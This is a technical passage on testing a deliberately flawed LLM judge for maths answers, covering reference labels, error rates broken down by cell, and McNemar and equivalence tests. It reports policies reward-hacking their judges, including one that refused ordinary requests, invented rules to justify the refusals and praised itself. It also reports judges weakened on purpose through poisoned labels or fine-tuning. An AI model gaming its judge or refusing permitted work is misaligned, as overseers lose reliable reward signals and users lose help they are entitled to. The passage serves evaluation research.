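Inserting a fixed sentence avoids the problem of rewriting, since the rest of the answer stays the same. The sentence still adds length, so it's worth comparing it with a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "The solution is set out in full above." The team's choice of which answers get the sentence also has a large effect on what the team can learn from the test.

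In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to answers in 80% of their training data. In one condition, the phrase appeared on the better answer 70% of the time and on the worse answer 30% of the time. In another, they reversed these proportions. They then tested each reward model on clean pairs and again with the phrase added only to the worse answer.

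| Where the phrase usually appeared in training | Accuracy on clean pairs | Accuracy with the phrase on the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| On the better answer | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| On the worse answer | 82.3% | 90.7% |

These are the figures for the standard reward model, without the correction that Li and colleagues propose. The model's high accuracy in the second row probably comes from having learned to mark down any answer with the phrase, rather than from resistance to flattery. If the researchers had added the phrase to the better answers instead, its accuracy would presumably have fallen. A test that puts the phrase only on bad answers can't distinguish a judge that ignores the phrase from one that penalizes it.

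The maths team would have the same gap if it added the claim only to wrong answers. It could confirm that the judge accepts 80% of them, but it would not notice that the judge also treats right answers differently when they contain the claim, which is the fault in the program described in the previous section.

Yang and colleagues added their phrase to both better and worse answers, with a probability of 0.3. This is fairer, but opposite effects can then cancel out in a single accuracy figure. If each answer gets the phrase independently, only the worse answer has it in 21% of pairs, and only the better answer has it in another 21%. A judge biased toward the phrase will tend to get the first group wrong and the second right, so the team should report accuracy for each group separately.

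Their comparison also fails to isolate the phrase's effect. On test data from the same source as the training data, accuracy fell from 70.6% to 59.2%. A judge that decided every pair containing one phrase by that phrase alone, and kept its usual accuracy on the rest, would score about 62%, so the phrase can't explain the whole drop. The likely reason is that the 70.6% comes from a different model, trained on clean data and tested on clean pairs, so the drop also includes any other effects of the altered training data. Giving the same judge the same answers with and without the phrase would measure the phrase's effect directly.

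When two versions are equally good, the team doesn't need an answer key, because an unbiased judge should prefer each one half the time. Li and colleagues used this standard to test for bias towards bold text and lists. Their standard reward model preferred bold text 89.0% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time, although only 0.7% and 1.4% of its training pairs wrongly favoured these formats. When they removed those pairs and trained again, the rates fell to 49.0% and 52.5%. A team can therefore use a few corrupted labels to weaken a judge by fine-tuning, but a few accidental bad labels can also create a strong flaw.

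### Where the reference labels come from

Exact computation is the best source of labels where possible. A program can label a sum, a CodeNames clue or an access decision without error, apart from bugs. Labels for school maths problems are nearly as reliable, since the dataset supplies the correct number and a program only has to compare it with the answer's final result.

That comparison becomes harder when a right answer can take several forms, such as 0.5 and one half, because rule-based checkers often reject the unexpected form. The one that Gupta and Joshi cite accepted no bad answers but rejected 10.4% of good ones. If the maths team used it to label 500 right and 500 wrong answers, it would label 52 of the right answers as wrong. The unmodified judge accepts about 49 of those 52, along with 25 of the 500 wrong answers. Its false acceptance rate would therefore appear to be 74 out of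 552, or 13%, instead of the true 5%. The labelling errors would shift the measured rate by about 8 points, which is more than the tolerance of 3 points.

Human experts can label answers that no program can check, but a single expert is often not enough. In the medical part of FindTheFlaws, several clinicians contributed to the reference labels. Recchia and colleagues then gave the same task to another clinician, who named the recorded error in only 34% of flawed solutions. The best model named it in 80%. For arguments about computer programs, experts named the recorded error 60% of the time. Some questions were too ambiguous to use, and the experts marked only 222 of the 319 medical samples and 120 of the 192 Lojban samples as reliable. A team that relies on experts should therefore use several for each probe and drop the probes they can't agree on.

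### Why another judge makes a poor answer key

The unmodified judge is fairly accurate, but it accepts 5% of wrong answers, so using its verdicts as labels would mark those answers as right. Its own measured error rate would be zero by definition, and any mistakes the weakened judge inherited from it would go undetected. Comparing the two judges can show what the weakening changed, but not which verdicts are correct.

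Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that a much stronger judge is not necessarily safe either. They used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model, as their gold-standard judge to score answers from 0 to 9, then fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores. Some of the Qwen3 judges gave a score directly, while others learned to reason first by imitating the gold-standard judge's reasoning. They trained three small policies on the Qwen3 judges' scores and had the gold-standard judge score the policies' answers to 1,000 held-out prompts.

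With the judges that scored directly, reward hacking was easy to see. The training judge's scores rose to near the maximum, while the gold-standard judge's scores eventually fell. With the larger reasoning judges, both sets of scores rose, slowly at first and then rapidly after about 700 to 1,000 training steps. Anyone who used the gold standard as the source of correct labels would have concluded that the policies trained with these larger judges were excellent.

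Liu and colleagues read more than 100 answers from one of the policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B, and found that it consistently refused ordinary requests, invented a rule to justify the refusal, and praised its own response. They rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions to target this behaviour, but the judge still gave high scores. GPT-4.1 made the same mistake on a public creative writing benchmark, where the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The policies based on two other models scored much lower there, so the result depends partly on the starting model.

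The policies fooled the gold-standard judge only when the training judge had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning. Liu and colleagues also trained reasoning judges without that step. The smaller one agreed with the gold standard almost as well (85.1 against 85.9 on a 100-point scale), but the policies trained with it hacked the reward in ordinary ways that the gold-standard judge detected. Learning to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning probably also passed on its blind spots. A judge weakened by a change of prompt has the same weights as the unmodified judge, so those two probably share even more blind spots.

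The judges' agreement with the gold standard on held-out examples from their own data source did not predict this. On 738 such examples, a 14-billion-parameter judge that scored directly had an agreement of 87.8, slightly above the small reasoning judge's 85.9, yet training against the two judges produced very different policies.

Zhou finds a similar weakness in judges that have no reference answer. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B writes answers to school maths problems, judges them itself, and trains to produce more of the kind it accepts. A separate program checks the answers against the correct numbers, but neither the judge nor the training process has access to its results. On 1,319 test problems, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Zhou kept accuracy low on purpose by switching off the model's reasoning.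 With reasoning on, the gap between acceptance and correctness was only about 9 to 13 percentage points.

After training, other judges also accepted many of the wrong answers: Llama-3.1-8B accepted 57%, Gemma-3-12B 92%, and the larger Qwen3-14B 77%. A panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma that accepted an answer only if all three approved still accepted 55%, or 581 wrong answers. Zhou attributes this to a shared blind spot, but most of the panel's failure is due to each judge's high error rate, since three judges with the same error rates and independent errors would have accepted about 497. A panel of better judges might do considerably better, though a team would need independent labels to confirm it.

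The most useful result for labelling is that a judge accepts far fewer wrong answers when it writes down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. When Zhou told the Qwen3-4B judge to recompute the solution before deciding, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though it could see the proposed answer throughout. A judge that solves the problem independently can accept a wrong answer only by making the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed the rate at which it gets those problems wrong, which was about 7% here.

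Writing a solution first only helps if the judge can solve the problem. On programming tasks, it made an 8-billion-parameter judge more reliable but a 1.7-billion-parameter one slightly less reliable. The method also requires an answer that can be matched exactly, which rules out essays and advice. Zhou's study is a single-author preprint that mostly uses small models, so its exact rates may not hold for judges a team would choose today.

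The maths team needs none of this because it has the correct results. It can still use the unmodified judge to find mistakes in the labels, by having people read every probe where the judge and the label disagree. With 1,000 probes and the judge's usual error rates, that is about 50 answers the judge gets wrong, plus most of the mislabelled ones. People should also read a random sample of the probes where the two agree. If they correct labels only where the judge disagrees, every correction will bring the labels closer to the judge's verdicts, and the judge will look more accurate than it is.

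## Breaking accuracy down by kind of error

With labelled probes, the team can run the weakened judge and count its mistakes. The usual summary is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels. Accuracy counts all mistakes together, so it doesn't show whether the judge makes the specified mistakes on the specified answers.

Judges with similar accuracy can make different kinds of error, as two examples from Gupta and Joshi's survey show. The language-model judge mentioned earlier wrongly accepted 33.6% of bad answers and wrongly rejected 16.2% of good ones. The reward model AceMath-7B-RM wrongly accepted only 2.0% of bad answers but wrongly rejected 39.2% of good ones. On an even mix of good and bad answers, their accuracies would be 75% and 79%, although the first often rewards bad answers and the second often fails to reward good ones. The rates come from different test sets, so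 they don't show which judge is better.

### Four measures and the judges they suit

In the table, V is the judge's score for an output and r* is its true score.

| Measure | Formula | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | Bad outputs accepted ÷ all bad outputs | Accept-or-reject judges |
| False rejection rate | Good outputs rejected ÷ all good outputs | Accept-or-reject judges |
| Selection error | P(worse output preferred) + ½ P(tie), over pairs of different true quality | Pairwise preferences and graded scores |
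| Signed gap | Average of V − r* | Graded scores on the same scale as the true score |

The false acceptance rate is the share of bad outputs that the judge accepts. Some papers instead report precision, the share of accepted outputs that are good, which also depends on how often the policy's outputs are good. The unmodified judge in the maths example accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. If half the policy's answers are right, 5% of the answers it accepts are wrong. If only a tenth are right, 32% of the answers the same judge accepts are wrong.

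Selection error is a poor choice for an accept-or-reject judge because it merges the two rates. Count acceptance as 1 and rejection as 0, and take a pair with one right and one wrong answer. The expression ½(1 + V(wrong) − V(right)) equals 1 if the judge prefers the wrong answer, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. Its average is

selection error = ½(false acceptance rate + false rejection rate)

So a judge whose only error is accepting 10% of wrong answers and a judge whose only error is rejecting 10% of right ones both have a selection error of 5%. Which kind of error is more common can matter even when the errors are random. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on code generation in which the false acceptance and false rejection rates always added up to 0.7. The policy finished at 14.6 when most of the errors were false acceptances and at 16.0 when most were false rejections, compared with 20.8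 for a judge without errors.

For graded scores, a team needs both selection error and the signed gap. Selection error is useful as a description of the judge, and Arunkumar and colleagues also use it to predict damage in training. On their probes, their judge with a language model inside had a selection error of 0.090 and a signed gap of −0.067, so it was slightly harsh and seldom misranked explanations. But on the policy's own explanations at the start of training, it gave an average score of 0.884 when the true score was 0.731, so it looked generous. The sign of the gap changed because the probes and the policy's explanations contain different mixes of good and bad work. A single signed gap for the whole judge can therefore mislead, and the team should report one for each cell.

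Overrating and underrating also cancel out in the signed gap. The average absolute difference between V and r* avoids that, but it is a weak guide to ranking. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' judges gave credit for citing the features that mattered and ignored any unnecessary ones. Its scores were off by 0.090 on average, and its selection error was 0.132. The judge that misread 15% of features was off by much more, 0.156, but its selection error was only slightly higher, at 0.143.

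A judge that only picks one of two outputs has no acceptance rate or signed gap, so selection error is the measure that remains. It still needs to be broken down by which output has the feature of interest. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) had five reward models compare right solutions to school maths problems, averaging 171 words, with wrong ones averaging 184. They then had a language model expand the right solutions to an average of 477 words and repeated the comparison. An older reward model based on DeBERTa preferred the wrong solution 50.5% of the time at first, which is no better than guessing, but only 16.3% of the time after the expansion, because it preferred long answers. A newer model from AllenAI got worse, with its error rate rising from 18.8% to 43.8%. A test set in which the right answers happened to be longer would therefore have made the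 DeBERTa model look like the better judge.

### The example judge in four cells

The team runs its weakened judge on 400 probes in each of four cells. The last column gives 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate the range of true rates consistent with the observed count.

| Answers | Accepted | Specification allows | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, with the claim | 384 (96%) | 92% to 98% | 93.6% to 97.5% |
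| Right, without the claim | 352 (88%) | 92% to 98% | 84.4% to 90.8% |
| Wrong, with the claim | 324 (81%) | 77% to 83% | 76.9% to 84.5% |
| Wrong, without the claim | 20 (5%) | 2% to 8% | 3.3% to 7.6% |

The judge has the intended flaw, since it accepts 81% of wrong answers with the claim and 5% of those without it. But it doesn't meet the specification, because it accepts only 88% of right answers without the claim. This shortfall is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of probes, since even the top of the interval is below 92%. Testing the unmodified judge on the same 400 answers would show whether the weakening caused it.

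The shortfall would matter in training. The judge rejects 12% of right answers without the claim and 4% of those with it, so the model variant could avoid two thirds of these rejections by adding the claim. It might then learn to make the claim in all its answers, including the right ones, even though the answer key mentions only wrong answers.

The 81% is within the limits, but its interval extends to 84.5%, above the specification's upper limit of 83%. The same number of probes was enough to reject the 88% but not enough to confirm the size of the intended flaw.

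Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this. Suppose half the policy's answers are right and 4% of each kind carry the claim. The unmodified judge's accuracy is 95.0%. A judge that meets the specification exactly scores

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × (0.04 × 20% + 0.96 × 95%) = 93.5%

and the judge the team measured scores

0.5 × (0.04 × 96% + 0.96 × 88%) + 0.5 × (0.04 × 19% + 0.96 × 95%) = 90.1%

The intended flaw raises acceptance of wrong answers that carry the claim by 75 percentage points, but these are only 2% of all answers, so it lowers accuracy by just 1.5 points. The unintended error is a shortfall of only 7 points on right answers without the claim, but these are 48% of all answers, so it lowers accuracy by 3.4 points, more than twice as much.

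A score of 93.5% also would not have shown that the flaw was present, because a judge that ignored the claim and accepted 8% of all wrong answers would score the same. On the probe set, where the four cells are equal in size, the measured judge scores only 74.5%.

The overall signed gap is even more misleading. The flaw makes the judge lenient, so a judge that met the specification would accept 1.5 percentage points more answers than it should. The measured judge accepts 1.8 points fewer, so anyone who saw only that figure would think the team had made its judge slightly too strict.

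Lyu and colleagues found the same problem in real judges. They measured six judges on their policy's own answers using balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on right answers and the accuracy on wrong ones. All six scored between 0.93 and 0.99, including the fine-tuned judge that often accepted a lone opening brace. Balanced accuracy corrects for an uneven mix of right and wrong answers, but not for the rarity of some kinds of wrong answer. Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses belonged to any of the 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answer in the study, so a judge could accept all 19 with almost no effect on its score.

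### Agreeing with a wrong user and with a right one

When the intended flaw is deference to the user, the breakdown has to separate cases where the user is right from cases where the user is wrong, because agreeing is a mistake only in the latter. Fein and colleagues did this for their five reward models, whose biases are accidental. They took multiple-choice questions from four datasets and kept those on which the reward model scored the right option highest. Then they added a sentence in which the user suggests an answer, and had the model score the options again. The model should never agree with a wrong suggestion, and it should always agree with a right one because it had already chosen that answer unaided.

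| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |

DeBERTa and the AllenAI model look alike when tested only with users who are wrong. When the user is right, the AllenAI model almost always agrees, as it would if it could tell right answers from wrong ones but often deferred. DeBERTa agrees about equally often whether the user is right or wrong, and in 40% of cases it switched away from a right answer after the user endorsed it. That is odd for a deferential judge and suggests that DeBERTa's choices are unstable whenever the prompt changes. A team that recorded "defers to the user 63% of the time" in its answer key would probably have misdescribed the fault.

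The rates also vary a lot between datasets. Skywork-Llama-8B accepted a user's wrong answer in 51.0% of cases on GSM8K-MC, a set of school maths problems, but in only 11.7% on PlausibleQA, where the wrong options are chosen to be plausible. The rates on the other two datasets were 30.5% for BigBench and 23.9% for MMLU. The smallest test set had 738 questions before filtering, so chance can't explain the gap of nearly 40 points between GSM8K-MC and PlausibleQA.

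Even the ranking of the models changes between datasets. The AllenAI model gave way more often than Skywork-Qwen-0.6B on the maths problems (75.6% against 59.6%) but less often on PlausibleQA (26.5% against 33.6%). The maths team's 81% is therefore weak evidence of how its judge would treat a chemistry answer that claims to have been checked. If the policy will train on several subjects, the breakdown needs separate cells for each one.

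The choice of questions within a cell also matters. In their breakdown by dataset, Fein and colleagues measure agreement with a right user on questions the reward model had got wrong by itself. Skywork-Llama-8B agreed with the right user in 27.3% to 50.2% of these cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 89.3% on questions it had already answered correctly. Both figures are useful, but recording both as "agreement with a right user" would be confusing.

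Measuring agreement with both right and wrong users also keeps researchers from mistaking a general drop in agreement for a drop in deference. Fein and colleagues tried to reduce deference by removing from each model's internal activations a direction associated with agreement. On MMLU, this lowered the AllenAI model's rate of giving way to a wrong user from 50.0% to 36.2%, but it also lowered the rate at which a right user could correct the model from 82.6% to 37.2%. On the maths problems, the model's rate of giving way to wrong users rose from 75.6% to 88.7%.

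### A critic that defers only on health

Brown, Kirch and colleagues trained a critic that was meant to defer on health questions and remain capable on everything else. The critic takes part in a debate, where it decides whether to agree with another model's answer. A researcher can check its flaw in the same way as a judge's, even though it does not supply a training reward. To create this flaw, the team prompted Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to be uncritical of claims about health, collected its responses, and fine-tuned the model on them without the instruction.

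For the test, another model answered exam questions and lied on a random half of them. Brown and colleagues kept only questions that the critic's model answered correctly when asked directly. Without this filter, they couldn't have told whether a critic that accepted a lie was deferring or didn't know the answer. A few lucky guesses probably got through, because the questions were multiple-choice and they asked each one only once.

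On 99 held-out health questions with a lie, the original model caught 56% of the lies (95% interval roughly 46% to 65%) and the fine-tuned critic caught 8% (roughly 4% to 15%), so fine-tuning clearly made the critic more deferential on health. The critic now misses 92% of the lies, but fine-tuning accounts for only 48 points of that, because the original model already missed 44% of the lies about facts it seemed to know.

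A full check would measure the critic separately on true and false answers about health and on true and false answers about other subjects. Brown and colleagues describe the critic as still capable outside health, but they report a rate only for lies about health. A critic that agreed with everything would also score very low on those lies. The 8% therefore shows that the critic defers on health, but not that it defers only on health. Fine-tuning can easily spread a habit beyond its intended subject, so the most useful rate to add is the one for lies about other subjects.

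The same experiment suggests that two judges with similar error rates in one cell can still differ in how well they train the critic. Brown and colleagues trained the critic with simulated judges that gave the correct reward in every case but one. When the critic agreed with a lie about health, the judge penalised it with a fixed probability and otherwise rewarded it. They also used two language models as judges and compared each with simulated judges that caught lies about health at a similar rate. Training with the language models removed slightly less of the critic's deference. Brown and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that a language model keeps missing the lie on the same questions, whereas the simulated judges' errors are independent. The language models may also have made mistakes in the other cells, where the simulated judges made none.

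### How finely to divide the cells

Splitting the probes into more cells can reveal more flaws, but it leaves fewer probes in each cell. The table shows the approximate margin of error, in percentage points, for a 95% interval.

| Probes in the cell | Rate near 5% or 95% | Rate near 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±6.0 | ±11.1 |
| 100 | ±4.3 | ±7.8 |
| 400 | ±2.1 | ±3.9 |
| 1,600 | ±1.1 | ±2.0 |

Suppose the maths team also wants to distinguish long answers from short ones, confident answers from neutral ones, and answers that cite an authority from those that don't. Crossing these three features with the original four cells gives 32 cells, so the team's 1,600 probes leave only 50 per cell. The margin of error for a 5% acceptance rate would then be 6 points, too wide to tell whether the rate had stayed within the team's 3-point tolerance.

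Giving every cell the same number of probes is also inefficient. To confirm a rate near 5% to within 3 points, the team needs about 200 probes. For a rate near 80%, it needs about 680, even if the measured rate exactly matches the target. If the measured rate is 81%, it is only 2 points below the upper limit of 83%, and the team would need nearly 1,500 probes to confirm that the true rate is below that limit. The team should therefore give most of its probes to the cell with the intended flaw.

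Large unplanned flaws take far fewer probes to find. If the judge normally accepts 5% of wrong answers, it will accept 5 or more out of 20 only about once in 400 tries. If it accepts 80% of one kind of wrong answer, it will almost certainly accept at least 5. Cells of 20 probes are therefore enough to check many kinds of answer for severe side effects, but they will often miss moderate ones. A kind with a 20% acceptance rate would reach 5 only 37% of the time.

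The team can also save probes by testing one extra feature at a time. If half the probes in each of the four cells are long and half are short, the team can compare 200 long answers with 200 short ones in every cell, then reuse the same probes to compare confident answers with neutral ones. These comparisons are less precise than the original rates, but far more precise than those from cells of 50. This approach can miss a flaw that appears only when two extra features occur together, such as accepting wrong answers only when they are both long and confident. The intended flaw also depends on a combination, since the claim is supposed to change the verdict only on wrong answers. The team should therefore cross any features it has reason to think work together.

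Published audits suggest which divisions are worthwhile. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that worked without reference answers and wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. They also describe a checker that accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. Someone who hadn't read the checker's code would probably not think to test large answers separately, and a probe set of school maths problems might contain few numbers that large. The maths team should at least divide its probes by difficulty, and could check whether the right answers its judge rejects are mostly to hard problems.

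Accuracy is also worth breaking down by wording, because training favours whichever wording works best. Lyu and colleagues grouped similar empty or manipulative answers into families and found that a single answer's acceptance rate could differ from its family's average by up to 67 percentage points.

When the team tests several wordings on the same problem, the verdicts are not independent. With *m* wordings per problem and a correlation of ρ between verdicts on the same problem, *n* probes are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ) independent ones. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 for the errors of rule-based checkers on eight responses to the same problem, part of which may reflect the problem's difficulty. At that value, 400 probes from 100 problems with four wordings each would be worth about 154 independent ones. The margin of error on the 80% would then be about 6 points instead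 of 4, so the team should use as many different problems as it can and fewer wordings per problem.

With many cells, some will also look faulty by chance. If the team checks 32 sound cells and flags any whose 95% interval excludes the cell's expected rate, it should expect one or two false alarms. The team should test flagged cells again on new probes and use only the new results to estimate the error, as with the best of many drafts.

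## Comparing with the unmodified judge to find side effects

In the maths example, the weakened judge accepted only 88% of right answers without the claim, which is too few. To learn whether the weakening caused this, the team runs the unmodified judge on the same answers and compares the two judges' verdicts on each one. The comparison shows only what the weakening changed, so the team still needs its labels to tell which verdicts are right.

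### The same probes under the same settings

If the two judges score different probes, a difference in the probes' difficulty can look like a side effect. This happens most easily when a team reuses old results for the unmodified judge. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected public test results for language models and for compressed versions of them, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. In some cases the original and the compressed model had no test questions in common, so the gap between their published scores was meaningless, and no one could have known this from the scores alone.

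The settings include everything between the probe and the verdict, such as the prompt template, the sampling temperature, and the code that extracts a verdict from the judge's reply. The extraction code can affect results more than the model does. When Singh applied a different extraction rule to the same output from one model, its reported accuracy on school maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6%. The maths judge's added instruction might make its replies longer, and the code might then miss some verdicts and count them as rejections. If the same code runs in training, this is a real side effect, because the policy will receive those rejections as rewards of zero.

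If the judge compares two outputs, the weakened and unmodified versions must also see them in the same order. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested Qwen 3 8B on JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons. The model was very consistent when asked the same question again (a reliability score of 0.979 out of 1), but it changed its verdict on 36.7% of pairs when the two answers swapped places. A team with such a judge should test both versions on every pair in both orders.

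### How often the unmodified judge disagrees with itself

Even without random sampling, a judge does not always give the same text the same verdict. Small rounding errors, which depend on the hardware and on which requests the server processes together, occasionally change a verdict. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) ran Llama-3.1 8B twice on 25,282 benchmark questions with the same command. On 1.3% of the questions, the model was right in one run and wrong in the other. When they changed the serving software, the number of processors or the type of processor, the figure was 2.4% to 2.8%. Overall accuracy changed by no more than 0.14 percentage points, because gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

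Random sampling adds much more variation. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that language-model judges agreed with themselves 86% of the time at a temperature of 1.0, a setting with a lot of randomness. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same judgement in all three runs on only 61.3% of MT-Bench cases. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, attributes between 38% and 100% of each judge's run-to-run variation to the chosen temperature of 0.7. A team that uses random sampling in training should therefore run both judges several times on each probe and compare how often each one accepts it. More runs make these acceptance rates more precise but don't make the verdicts more correct.

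The team should run the unmodified judge at least twice on every probe, even with random sampling turned off. The number of verdicts that differ between runs is a baseline for the comparison with the weakened judge. At the rates Kübler and colleagues measured, 5 to 11 verdicts out of 400 would change between identical runs. The team's judge could have a higher or lower rate, especially if it writes long explanations before its verdict.

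Rerunning the unmodified judge also corrects for a bias that arises when probes are chosen by its earlier verdicts. Suppose the team builds a cell from 400 right answers that the unmodified judge accepted in an earlier run. If 2% of the verdicts change by chance in a new run, 8 acceptances become rejections, and no rejections become acceptances because the cell had none to begin with. The weakened judge would then seem stricter even if the weakening had done nothing. Comparing it with a new run of the unmodified judge avoids this error, because chance reduces acceptances in both runs.

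### Testing the suspicious cell

On the 400 right answers without the claim, the unmodified judge accepts 380 and the weakened judge accepts 352.

| | Weakened judge accepts | Weakened judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Unmodified judge accepts** | 346 | 34 |
| **Unmodified judge rejects** | 6 | 14 |

The 360 answers on which the judges agree tell the team nothing about the direction of any change, so the test uses only the other 40. If the weakening had no effect on the acceptance rate, each changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. Write *b* for the number that went from accept to reject and *c* for the number that went from reject to accept. With *b* + *c* tosses, *b* has an expected value of (*b* + *c*)/2 and a variance of (*b* + *c*)/4. Subtracting the expected value from *b*, squaring the result and dividing by the variance gives the McNemar statistic,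 named after the statistician who introduced it in 1947:

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (34 − 6)² / 40 = 19.6

Values above 3.84 occur by chance about 5% of the time. The exact probability of a split at least as uneven as 34 to 6 in 40 coin tosses is about 1 in 120,000, so the weakening almost certainly made the judge stricter on these answers.

The team also needs to know how large the change is. Count each probe as +1 if the verdict went from accept to reject, −1 if it went the other way, and 0 if it stayed the same. The average is 28/400, a loss of 7 percentage points. Kübler and colleagues give the variance of these values, which here is

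(34 + 6)/400 − (28/400)² = 0.0951

Dividing by 400 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.54 points. The 95% interval is therefore 7 ± 3.0, or a loss of about 4 to 10 points. The whole interval exceeds the 3-point tolerance, so the team cannot accept this side effect.

If the team had treated the two acceptance rates as coming from separate sets of answers, the interval would have been 3.2 to 10.8 points. Comparing the judges answer by answer is more precise because it removes the variation in difficulty that both judges share. The gain in precision is often larger. For typical compressed models, Kübler and colleagues calculate that ignoring the pairing makes the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is.

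Most of the precision comes from probes near the borderline, where a verdict can easily change. Kübler and colleagues ran a model ten times with some randomness on 12,032 exam questions and found 5,604 on which it was always right or always wrong. Removing those questions left just over half the test set, which still contained 89% of the changes caused by one form of compression. A team could use this method to look for side effects with fewer probes. It should not compare the resulting rate with its tolerance, because verdicts change more often on borderline probes than across the whole cell.

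### Why finding no difference isn't enough

To claim that the weakening left one of the other cells unchanged, the team has to show that any change is smaller than its tolerance. Finding no significant change isn't enough, because a test on very few probes will rarely detect a difference even when the weakening caused one.

The standard method uses two one-sided tests. One tests whether the data rule out a loss of 3 points or more, and the other tests whether they rule out a gain of 3 points or more. The cell passes if both are ruled out at the 5% level, which is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval to lie between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because it leaves out 5% at each end, matching the 5% level of each test.

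| Probes | Accept to reject | Reject to accept | McNemar statistic | Change in acceptance (90% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 34 | 6 | 19.6 | −9.5 to −4.5 points | Outside the tolerance |
| 400 | 5 | 5 | 0 | −1.3 to +1.3 points | Within the tolerance |
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −4.7 to +4.7 points | Undecided |
| 1,600 | 24 | 8 | 8.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 points | Changed, but within the tolerance |

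The McNemar statistic is zero in both the second and third rows, but only the cell with 400 probes passes. The last row shows the opposite case, in which a large sample reveals a real change that is too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026), which tested 12 models on a set of puzzles in English and Korean, found this pattern in four of them. They did significantly better in one language, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, within the 10-point margin the researchers had set.

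The interval for 50 probes is rough because it relies on an approximation that works poorly for small counts. Exact binomial methods are safer. If one of 50 verdicts changes from accept to reject, an exact calculation allows a true rate of such changes as high as 9%, so the cell is even further from passing than the interval suggests. The choice of method can also matter in large samples when a result is near the threshold. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compares two models on 10,042 questions and reports a p-value of 0.049 from the usual approximation but 0.054 from the exact test.

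Undecided results are common. Singh applied both kinds of test to 1,707 comparisons between original and compressed models, with a tolerance of 2 points. In 69% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones, the data could show neither a difference nor equivalence. Of 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, none stated a tolerance in advance. The maths team did, by writing its 3-point tolerance into its specification.

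### How many probes an equivalence test needs

The number of probes depends on how often the judges disagree. If *d* is the share of probes on which the verdict changes and *m* is the tolerance, the formula is

n = ((1.645 + z)² × d) / m²

where 1.645 comes from the 5% level and *z* from the chance of passing that the team wants for a harmless change. Singh uses *z* = 0.842, the usual value for a chance of 80%, and assumes that the true difference is zero. In that situation, though, the estimate can miss on either side, so 0.842 gives a chance of only about 60%. For 80%, *z* has to be 1.282.

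With a tolerance of 3 points, the team needs 238 probes if the judges disagree on 2.5% of them. If the judges disagree on 10%, as in the suspicious cell, the team needs about 950, even when the disagreements cancel out exactly. Halving the tolerance would multiply either number by four. A small true difference in acceptance also raises the requirement. If the weakening lowers acceptance by 1 point, only 2 points of the tolerance remain, and the team needs about 390 probes instead of 238. These figures assume independent probes, so a team that tests several wordings of each problem needs more.

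The formula for the interval fails when no verdict changes, because it gives a width of zero for any number of probes. In that case, the rule of three gives an approximate upper limit of 3/*n* for the true rate of changes, where *n* is the number of probes. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no changes is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which equals 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If no verdict changes in 400 probes, the true rate is probably below 0.75%, but with only 20 probes it could be nearly 15%.

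If the team tests 32 cells for side effects, the Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by 32, which raises the threshold for the McNemar statistic from 3.84 to about 10. The suspicious cell, at 19.6, would still exceed it. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/32, the next with 0.05/31, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that is too large.

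To claim that the whole judge is sound outside the intended flaw, the team needs every cell to pass the equivalence test. The team doesn't need to correct for multiple tests, because a bad cell still has only a 5% chance of passing. But a sound judge may fail by chance. If each cell has an 80% chance of passing, all four cells pass 41% of the time, and all of 32 cells pass less than 0.1% of the time. This is a good reason to use more probes than the formula gives.

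Pooling the cells outside the intended flaw can also reveal a small change across all of them that may be too weak to see in any one. Kübler and colleagues found a 0.79-point drop in a model's accuracy this way. The model showed no decline on some of their six benchmarks, but the pooled decline was far too large to be due to chance. Pooling works poorly when only one cell has changed, so the team should look at both the pooled result and the largest change in a single cell.

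### Equal rates can hide changed verdicts

A cell can pass the equivalence test even when many verdicts have changed. If 25 of the 400 answers go from accept to reject and 25 go the other way, the 90% interval is ±2.9 points and the cell passes, although one verdict in eight has changed. The judge may, for instance, have started to reject short answers and accept long ones, which a policy could learn to exploit.

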